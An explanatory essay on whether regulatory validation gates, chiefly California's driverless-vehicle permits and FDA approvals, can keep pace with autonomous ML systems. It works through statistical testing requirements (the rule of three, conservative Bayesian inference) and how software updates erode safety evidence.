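# Whether Validation Gates Can Keep Pace with Growing Autonomy in Safety-Critical AI

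## What a validation gate does and why autonomy strains it

A validation gate is a decision point where someone with the power to refuse must accept evidence that a system is safe before it can be used, or used more widely. Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear reactors pass through such gates. They are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can cause death, serious injury or comparable damage. Engineers are now using machine learning in safety-critical systems, including medical imaging, avionics and self-driving cars. These systems act with less supervision than older machines and change more often, so it is unclear whether the gates can keep up.

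California's permit for cars without a driver is a good example of a validation gate. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, issued by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), bars a manufacturer from operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside a testing programme until the DMV has approved its application. For an ordinary car, the applicant must first drive at least 50,000 test miles in autonomous mode on public roads. It must also submit crash reports, records of hard braking and stuck vehicles, and a description of its safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The DMV approves the application if it is complete and the testing satisfies the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The clause sets no numerical limit for that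 risk, so approval depends heavily on the DMV's judgement.

Few companies reach the final permit stage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, six had permits to test without one, and three had ever received a permit for driverless deployment. One of the three, Cruise, later lost its permit. These figures do not measure how often the department refuses a permit, since companies also drop out because they lack money or a working product.

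Each permit covers an "operational design domain", the stated conditions in which the system may work, such as places, speeds, weather and times of day. A manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside this domain. It must apply again to add a new area or type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or change the hours of operation. The new application must include an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, at least 25,000 further test miles.

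The evidence for such a permit comes from verification and validation. In general engineering usage, verification checks a system against its written requirements, and validation checks whether a system that meets them does what people need in real use. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, explain how the distinction works in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but meets a situation beyond its abilities. Under this standard, verification covers scenarios that engineers already know to be dangerous, and validation covers dangerous scenarios they have not yet tested. For example, engineers verify a car by checking that it brakes for a pedestrian who steps out at a known distance. They validate it by driving it for months to find other situations it can't handle, a search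 with no natural end.

Neither activity can show that a system is perfectly safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by the frequency and severity of harm, and counts a system as safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates. That level is partly a social choice and differs between, for example, commercial and military flights.

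### Autonomy as a scale

Autonomy is the range of decisions a system makes and carries out without a person approving or correcting them. The usual scale for road vehicles, SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving automation into six levels according to who drives and who takes over when the system cannot continue.

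| Level | Name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The person, with help in either steering or speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The person, who watches the road while the system steers and controls speed | The person |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, in certain conditions | The person, on request |
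| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, within its operating domain | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, in all conditions | The system |

An SAE International level describes the role that the design gives each party, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver under the SAE scale. The level alone is also a poor guide to how hard the task is. A shuttle that drives slowly around a campus and a taxi that merges onto a freeway can both be Level 4, so a useful description of a system's autonomy must also include its operating domain.

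The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is the important one for safety evidence because a person no longer serves as the fallback. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, supervises the system and can take control at any time. A Level 4 car has to bring itself to what the rules call a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash. Under these rules, a remote assistant can give the car information or a revised goal but does not drive it. This can help a car that has stopped because it cannot determine how to proceed, but it is much less useful when the car miscalculates a gap in traffic and does not detect the error.

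Hodge and colleagues conclude that once no qualified person is standing by to handle unusual situations, the developer of any autonomous system has to argue that the system itself will meet safety standards throughout its working life, under all the conditions the developer can anticipate.

Removing a supervising driver raises the reliability that a system must demonstrate. Suppose the system makes dangerous errors at a rate *e* per mile, and the driver corrects a share *c* of them. The rate of uncorrected errors is *e*(1 − *c*) with the driver and *e* without. To keep the risk the same after removing the driver, the developer must cut the system's own error rate by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*). In a hypothetical case where the driver caught 99 of every 100 errors, the system would have to become a hundred times more reliable, and the developer would need evidence of that improvement.

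Real supervisors lose track of the situation, as the National Academies' committee points out, and sometimes take the wrong action. Where supervision was poor, removing it does less harm than the formula would suggest with a high *c*.

### The argument for controls that scale

The case for making gates more demanding as autonomy grows has five premises.

1. The less people correct a system's errors, the more reliable the system itself must be to reach a given level of safety.
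2. A wider operating domain multiplies the situations that the evidence must cover.
3. Frequent updates age the evidence, because reviewers examined an earlier version of the system.
4. Many copies of one system share the same faults, so harm can spread across a whole fleet at once.
5. The risk that society tolerates does not rise merely because a machine has taken over from a person.

If all five premises hold, the evidence and review behind a permit must grow with the system's autonomy, or the gate will let through risks it is meant to block. The last premise is a value judgement, and people may reasonably reject it for a technology with large benefits. The premise about human correction is almost arithmetic, although the share of errors that people catch has to be measured. The other three are empirical, and how strongly they apply varies by system.

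Some technologies make the missing reliability harder to supply than others. The National Academies' committee notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while existing standards for safety-critical software support failure rates below one in a billion. It judges that gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, since a misread image does not always cause a crash and a car gets many views of the same object. But the gap explains why the committee wants designs that stay safe while the system's perception is uncertain, for instance by slowing down and leaving more room.

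Wider operating domains are harder to validate because hazards can depend on combinations of conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that is dangerous in a certain spot only if other obstacles are in certain places too. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, and an eleventh doubles the number. Most combinations will not matter, and a system that generalises well does not need a separate test for each. But the National Academies' committee warns that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, which is itself hard to define. Operating domains are nevertheless widening. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that the department enlarged the territory of Waymo, the state's largest driverless taxi company, in November 2025. Until then, the company could drive only on the San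 Francisco Peninsula, in San Jose and, in the south, mainly within Los Angeles.

California's list of changes that require a new approval covers the level of automation, the roads, the area, the speed, the hours, the vehicle model and the removal of restrictions, but not changes to the driving software. Under the rules, manufacturers must issue updates when safety requires them, and they validate those updates themselves. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, reviewed American, British and European policy on AI systems that act in the physical world, and found the rules for robots poorly suited to machines that keep learning after release. How much of the existing evidence an update invalidates is still an open question in each case, because an update can be anything from a corrected map entry to a retrained vision model.

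On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, three of the company's cars had entered the same construction closure on Highway 101, and the department cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrective measures. In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said the events at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries. Three cars entering the same closure is what one would expect from identical software meeting the same scene, but it does not prove a common software fault, because three human drivers might also follow one another into a badly marked closure. Waymo evidently thought the problem was general, since it stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned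 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts the California halt as the second that year. An advantage of identical software is that a good repair can reach every car as quickly as a bad one.

The main objection to this argument is that a gate withholds benefits along with harms. If an autonomous system is safer than the people it would replace, each month of review leaves the more dangerous arrangement in place, and the resulting deaths do not appear in anyone's incident reports. The National Academies' committee accepts that setting tolerable risk too high damages safety and setting it too low damages innovation. Some of the best evidence also comes only from use, so a gate that demands everything in advance may prevent anyone from gathering it. These objections don't refute the premises, but they show that more scrutiny is not automatically safer and that the harm caused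 by delay has to count against any gate.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

People worried about regulators falling behind before the present wave of AI. Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies were developing ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. According to Marchant, this leaves some problems governed by outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight. The mismatch in speed is called the "pacing problem", which is also the subtitle of the book containing that chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland writes that regulations often address a "snapshot" of a technology that has already changed.

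A lagging rule can also hold a technology back. California prohibited autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more until it adopted the new regulations, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced in April. Even when the law keeps up, a gate may not, because a legislature can write a sensible, up-to-date rule that requires more evidence than anyone can collect between two releases.

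The other classic statement comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge was writing about the social effects of whole technologies, but approving a single product raises a smaller version of the same problem. Before deployment there is little operating experience to judge by, and afterwards passengers, investments and perhaps whole transport services depend on the permit.

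Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect Collingridge's remedies, which include keeping options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and making decisions that are easy to correct. Decisions about software are easier to correct than decisions about a dam or a power station. The DMV can cut a company's fleet, hours or territory, or put a human driver back in the car, and the freeway ban shows that it can act without revoking the whole permit. A large fleet running one system looks worse for keeping options open. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few very large ones, and a thousand cars with identical software resemble one large unit in this respect.

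### When a gate keeps pace

"Keeping pace" needs a definition that a gate could fail. A gate keeps pace if *E* + *R* < *C*, where *E* is the time it takes to gather the evidence a release needs, *R* is the time it takes to review that evidence, and *C* is the time until a change, such as the next release or expansion, makes the result obsolete. The safety standard must stay fixed when applying this test, because lowering the standard can make any gate faster.

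California's DMV has 30 business days to tell an applicant whether its file is complete, and another 30 to return a complete file whose contents are deficient, or about twelve weeks in all. Suppose a company issues new driving software every month. After twelve weeks, it would be two or three versions ahead of the one in its application. If those updates changed how the car perceives or plans, *C* was one month and the gate failed the test, even though the permit remains valid. The evidence would still apply if the updates changed only the passenger display.

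The test is harder to apply to general-purpose AI agents because they have no fixed operating domain, so it is unclear when an expansion begins. For a driverless car, the terms are definite, and *E* is most likely to be the largest because it grows as the failures that the evidence must rule out become rarer.

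## How much testing a safety claim needs

The most direct evidence of safety is a long period of use without a dangerous failure. The length needed depends on the failure rate (the expected number of dangerous failures per mile, hour or use) that an assessor wants to rule out.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same probability *p* of causing a death in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5 percent, a car this dangerous would rarely produce a clean record, so a clean record is good evidence that the car is safer than that. To reach a confidence level *C*, the assessor sets the chance equal to 1 − *C* and solves for the distance:

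*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. At 95 percent confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3, so the car has to drive about 3/*p* miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The value of *p* is a confidence bound, an upper limit on the failure rate that the evidence supports at the stated confidence. A bound at 50 percent confidence requires 0.7/*p* miles, and one at 99 percent requires 4.6/*p*.

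The 95 percent means that a car with a failure rate above *p* would pass the test at most one time in twenty. The chance that a car that passes is safe need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely the car was to be safe before anyone tested it.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, applied the rule to American roads, where crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The benchmark changes from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles because a higher death rate is easier to match.

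Aviation sets a much harder target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the best-known figure for civil airliners, less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log those hours. The target is reasonable because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, it still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

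*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces the same arithmetic in the vehicle standard ISO 21448. In the standard's worked example, on automatic emergency braking, engineers take the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions as the limit for unwanted braking, then convert that limit into a distance to drive in testing.

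### Test fleets and small improvements

Kalra and Paddock calculated how long the driving would take with a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, running 24 hours a day, year-round, at an average of 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would cover about 22 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to reach 275 million in the best case, in which no one dies.

Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers takes much longer. Suppose that its true death rate is 20 percent lower, or 0.872 per 100 million miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. A count of 43 varies by chance by roughly its square root, 6.6, so a gap of 11 deaths is only just wide enough for 95 percent confidence. The imaginary fleet would need 225 years to drive that far, and even then the trial would have only an even chance of detecting the improvement. In general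 the distance is

*n* = λ (1.645 + *z*)² / (*h* − λ)²

where *h* is the human death rate, λ is the car's, and *z* is 0 for an even chance of detection or 0.842 for an 80 percent chance. Raising the chance to 80 percent brings the total to 11 billion miles. The gap between the two rates enters as a square, so small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. For a car that is 5 percent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

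Their results for commoner events are far lower. The years in the table are for the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
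| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The first row is too optimistic for injuries and crashes, since no fleet drives millions of miles in traffic without being hit. The human benchmark is also debatable. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a new car has an advantage regardless of its software.

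### Reliability growth and redundant software

Engineers have tried to save testing time by using the trend in a program's failures. They test the program until it fails, repair the fault and resume testing, and the gaps between failures usually lengthen. A reliability growth model fits a curve to these gaps to predict the failure rate after the latest repair.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used earlier data on six programs to estimate how long testing would take. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. They set a target suited to flight control, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight with ten inputs a second, and generously assumed that the trend would continue perfectly. Even so, engineers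 would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Testing finds frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires another long run without failures.

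Redundancy protects less well against software faults than against hardware faults. Identical computers fail separately because their parts wear out at different times. If three computers vote on every output, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. Software engineers copied the idea by having separate teams write several programs to one specification, but programs fail because people made mistakes, and different people often make similar ones.

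Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even teams with no contact will write programs that tend to fail together if some inputs are hard for everyone. Several versions are still more reliable than one, but developers cannot calculate how much more reliable without knowing how often the versions fail together.

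Measuring how often redundant software versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overrate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

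In the certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, aviation regulators set no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could justify one, and rely instead on good development practice. In Littlewood and Strigini's summary, the industry requires a very low failure probability but, since no one can prove it, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Defenders of this approach can point to scheduled air transport, which Strigini (2025) acknowledges has been remarkably safe.

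That record is good evidence that careful development can produce very reliable software, but weaker evidence about any particular new system. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that in twenty years the profession had collected little hard evidence on how much each recommended practice helps. They also argue that the limit to what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on what else the assessor knows about it. They reject the idea of a single fixed limit, which others had attributed to them.

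### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before road testing starts, an assessor usually has some confidence that the car meets its safety target, based on design reviews and component verification. Bayesian statistics combines this prior confidence with test results, but it ordinarily requires a complete prior distribution, a curve that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify a whole curve, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape they chose.

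*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a lower bound on the failure rate and a confidence θ that the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. In the paper's example, ε is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers. The lower bound is one death per million billion miles, rather than zero, because tyres and engines would sometimes fail catastrophically even if the software were perfect.

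Infinitely many curves fit these statements. Zhao and colleagues proved that the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test puts all the probability on two failure rates. When the test produces no deaths, a share θ is at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. The remaining 1 − θ is immediately above *p*, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. A car with that second failure rate doesn't meet the claim but is the hardest such car to catch, since a more dangerous one would be less likely to get through the test without a death.

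Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can have after *n* miles without a death:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to *C* and solving for *n* gives, very nearly,

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*p* − ε)

If prior confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is 90 percent, the odds in favour of that claim start at 9 to 1. To reach 95 percent confidence, the test has to raise them to 19 to 1, a factor of only 2.1. The natural logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75, and dividing it by *p* − ε gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million from the rule of three. If prior confidence is 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

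A single death greatly increases the distance a car must drive to support a safety claim. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a stricter claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, with 90 percent prior confidence, needs 3.9 billion miles of driving after one death. The table applies their formula to the claim of human-level safety. The first column of distances includes their two published results, and the remaining figures are calculated here from the same assumptions.

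| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.49 billion |

After one death, the worst-case curve places the share θ at the floor instead of at ε, because a death is least likely if the car is almost perfect. Strong prior confidence then saves little driving. The result is sensitive to the floor, which the assessor has to estimate. Raising the floor to one death per 100 billion miles would cut the requirement at 90 percent prior confidence from 1.56 billion miles to about 710 million. Under the classical method, which uses no prior, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

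As the row for 95 percent shows, an assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no test. Even the 69-million-mile test is weak evidence by itself, because a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 47 percent chance of completing it without a death. Cutting 206 million miles from the test is therefore only as justified as the assessor's prior confidence of 90 percent.

Those reasons are hard to find. Zhao and colleagues suggest backing up the learned driving software with a simpler safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for the second approach. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected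 chance of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight earlier successes. For driverless cars, each success would have to be a car already known to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, which would take billions of miles of driving to establish.

Examiners license people to drive after a short road test. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, told a committee of the US Congress that a similar test could show that a driverless car has basic skills but could not assess its safety. The difference is that decades of records show how often people who pass the test go on to crash, while no such records exist for a new kind of driver.

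The method is also easy to misuse. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst-case curve for one question, such as the expected failure rate, gives overconfident results when used for another, such as whether the rate is below a limit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) found a similar problem with incomplete records of a safety monitor, which can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the log records only that the monitor failed, and not how, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

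### Commoner events, other models and lower targets

Injuries and minor crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so developers can use them to test a safety claim sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison in which driverless Waymo cars had an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with reported injuries than human drivers, after only 7.1 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used different methods and found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

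These studies support a claim about deaths only if we assume that the remaining injury crashes are not much deadlier on average. The death rate is the rate of injury crashes multiplied by the average number of deaths in each. If a car has 80 percent fewer injury crashes but the remaining ones are five times as deadly, the number of deaths stays the same. Nothing in these studies suggests that this is happening, and a car that avoids most injuries probably avoids many deaths too. But the mix of crashes does change. In one set of figures from Waymo, its cars had 8 intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would have had 155. For head-on crashes the numbers were 6 and 7, far too close to show a difference. Teoh and colleagues also note that the driverless cars did not use freeways during their study period, so the results provide little evidence about crashes at freeway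 speeds.

Disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the system, are even more common, but they are a worse substitute. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a real danger. As the system improves, drivers may also trust it more and watch it less closely. Disengagements would then fall partly because supervision had worsened.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that RAND and others used the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Using a method designed for small counts, Young calculated that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China needed only "millions" of miles to show a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, but that a fleet in Sweden, where roads are much safer, needed 1.9 billion miles.

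The objection is right about the normal distribution, though the error does not always make the test too long. For a car that is 90 percent safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula for an even chance of detection gives a test of about 31 million miles. A car no safer than a human driver would have a 72 percent chance of driving that far without a death, so the test would prove almost nothing. The 275 million figure does not use the normal distribution. Young's mid-P method counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a test without deaths, this lowers the required distance from 3/*p* to 2.3/*p*, or 211 million miles at the American death rate of 2013. The choice of model matters for the multi-billion-mile totals, but at that death rate it cannot reduce hundreds of millions of miles to a few million.

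Lowering the reliability target makes a much bigger difference. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for farms and factories, where a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles might be acceptable. The rule of three then requires about 3,000 miles without a failure, and conservative Bayesian inference with 90 percent prior confidence requires fewer than 1,000. Similarly, British nuclear guidance barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. A developer can support a claim of one failure per 10,000 demands with 30,000 successful demands, and the plant's designers have to provide the rest of the safety by other means, such as a separate protection system.

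Systems that act rarely are also easier to test, because engineers can present the demands much faster than they arise in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system with ten inputs a second to their target for a ten-hour flight would take more than a million years. If the system had one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this input rate, but a car's driving software has to respond continuously.

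### What a clean test record supports

California's requirement of 50,000 test miles before a driverless permit is tiny on this scale. Even if the car drove every mile without help or incident, the rule of three would show only that it causes fewer than 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, about 5,500 times the human rate. The same record would show only that its crash rate is below about 30 times the reported rate for human drivers. The mileage can expose a grossly unsafe car, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case and its own judgement for almost everything else.

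A larger programme, such as the fleet of 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined, could rule out a death rate more than about 13 times that of human drivers after a year without a death. It could also detect a large reduction in ordinary crashes. Testing is much better at exposing a dangerous system than at confirming a safe one. A car as safe as a human driver has only about a 1 percent chance of causing a death in its first million miles, so a death that early is strong evidence that the car is less safe.

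The time needed to gather the evidence on deaths, *E*, is more than a decade with a fleet of 100 cars, even if the car never changes and never kills anyone. No gate that waits for this evidence can keep pace with software that changes every few months. The practical way to shorten *E* is to put more cars on the road, which for a commercial service means letting it operate before the evidence is complete. When Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need about 20 years to complete 300 million miles. The service then grew quickly and passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). But the rule of three applies to a car that stays the same throughout, and Waymo's crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026 alone cover three versions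 of its software.

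## What remains of the evidence when the system is updated

A crash record that covers three versions of the driving software mixes three failure rates, and passengers now ride only with the latest version. How much the older miles count as evidence depends on how sure an assessor is that the updates didn't make the software less safe. Medical regulators face the same problem when makers of diagnostic software retrain it on new data, and a US procedure allows some of those updates without a new review.

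### Why retraining starts a new count

Engineers often repair a conventional program by changing only a few lines, and they can argue that the rest will behave as before. Retraining a neural network adjusts its numerical weights together, so its output can change on any input, including inputs the old version handled correctly.

Suppose a model misreads 100 of 10,000 scans and its retrained successor misreads 80. The new model may have corrected 50 of the old errors and misread 30 scans that the old model read correctly. It makes fewer errors overall, but doctors cannot anticipate the new ones from their years of experience with the old model.

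For this reason, Zhao and colleagues treat a car's failure rate as new and unknown after a thorough retraining or a change of software architecture. They discuss one argument for keeping the old rate. If a simple, separately verified safety system catches nearly all dangerous errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned software changes. They call this a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors and the safety system may not catch them as well.

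### Carrying miles from one version to the next

Zhao and colleagues proved a second theorem about how much of version A's record an assessor can use for version B. As in the 69-million-mile test, the assessor has a confidence θ of 90 percent that A meets the goal ε, and assumes that no car's death rate can be below a tiny floor *f*. The assessor also has a confidence φ that B is no more dangerous than A. The goal is to establish with 95 percent confidence that B's death rate is no higher than the human rate *p*.

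The curve that leaves the assessor least confident in B puts all the probability on three cases.

| Case | Weight | If 99% sure that B is no worse | If 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions just meet the goal | φ + θ − 1 | 89% | 70% |
| Both are slightly more dangerous than human drivers | 1 − θ | 10% | 10% |
| A is almost perfect, but B is slightly more dangerous than human drivers | 1 − φ | 1% | 20% |

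Write *g* for φ + θ − 1. After *a* miles on A and *b* miles on B, all without a death, Bayes' rule gives

confidence in B = *g*(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / [*g*(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − *f*)ᵃ(1 − *p*)ᵇ]

A's clean record makes it less likely that both versions are dangerous, because a dangerous A would have had only a 47 percent chance of producing that record. It is not evidence against A being almost perfect and B being dangerous, since an almost perfect car passes nearly every test.

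With φ at 80 percent, A's 69 million miles change the three weights to about 0.695, 0.047 and 0.2. The odds that B is safe are then 0.695 to 0.247, or 2.8 to 1. Confidence of 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, so B's own test has to multiply the odds by 6.8. Dividing the natural logarithm of 6.8 by *p* − ε gives about 177 million miles, close to the roughly 170 million that Zhao and colleagues report. With φ at 99 percent, the odds before B's own test are 15.5 to 1, and B needs only about 19 million miles. The table gives more results from the same formula.

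| | 99% sure that B is no worse | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in B before either version has driven | 89% | 70% |
| Confidence in B after A's 69 million miles | 94% | 74% |
| Miles that B still needs | 19 million | 177 million |
| Miles that B would need if A had never driven | 79 million | 194 million |

A's record therefore saves B 60 million miles of driving if the assessor is 99 percent sure of the update, but only 17 million if the assessor is 80 percent sure.

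In the 80 percent case, version B needs more than twice the 69 million miles that version A needed, even though B is probably no worse and inherits a clean record. Zhao and colleagues explain that A's test was short only because the assessor began with 90 percent confidence that A met the goal. Being 80 percent sure that B is no worse than A guarantees only 70 percent confidence that B meets it. Discarding A's record and testing B from scratch would take 69 million miles only if engineers had verified B's own design well enough to justify the same 90 percent confidence.

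Driving A for longer does not help much. If an assessor is 80 percent sure that B is no worse than A, confidence in B never rises above about 77 percent without testing B itself. After several hundred million miles, further clean driving by A lowers that confidence, because such a record is more likely if A is almost perfect than if it merely meets the goal. An assessor who is 99 percent sure that B is no worse can skip testing B once A has driven about 93 million miles, but for an assessor who is less than about 96 percent sure, no record for A is long enough. Only an assessor who is certain that B is no worse can count all of A's miles as if B had driven them.

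So the result depends mainly on φ, which is hard to justify. One source of evidence for it is the record of past updates. By the formula from Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, three harmless updates out of three support 80 percent confidence that the next one will be harmless. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 harmless updates out of 98, and each would need its own long test to confirm that it was harmless.

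Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take about ten months to drive 19 million miles and eight years to drive 177 million. A fleet of 3,000 cars driven at the same rate could cover 19 million miles in under two weeks, but only if the company put the unproven version in all of them. The same theorem applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city, with the two cities in place of the two versions.

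### How the FDA approves updates in advance

*The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI for sale by September 2026. Most took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate). A maker normally has to file a new submission before it releases a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a company retrained its software every few months, it would have a submission under review much of the time.

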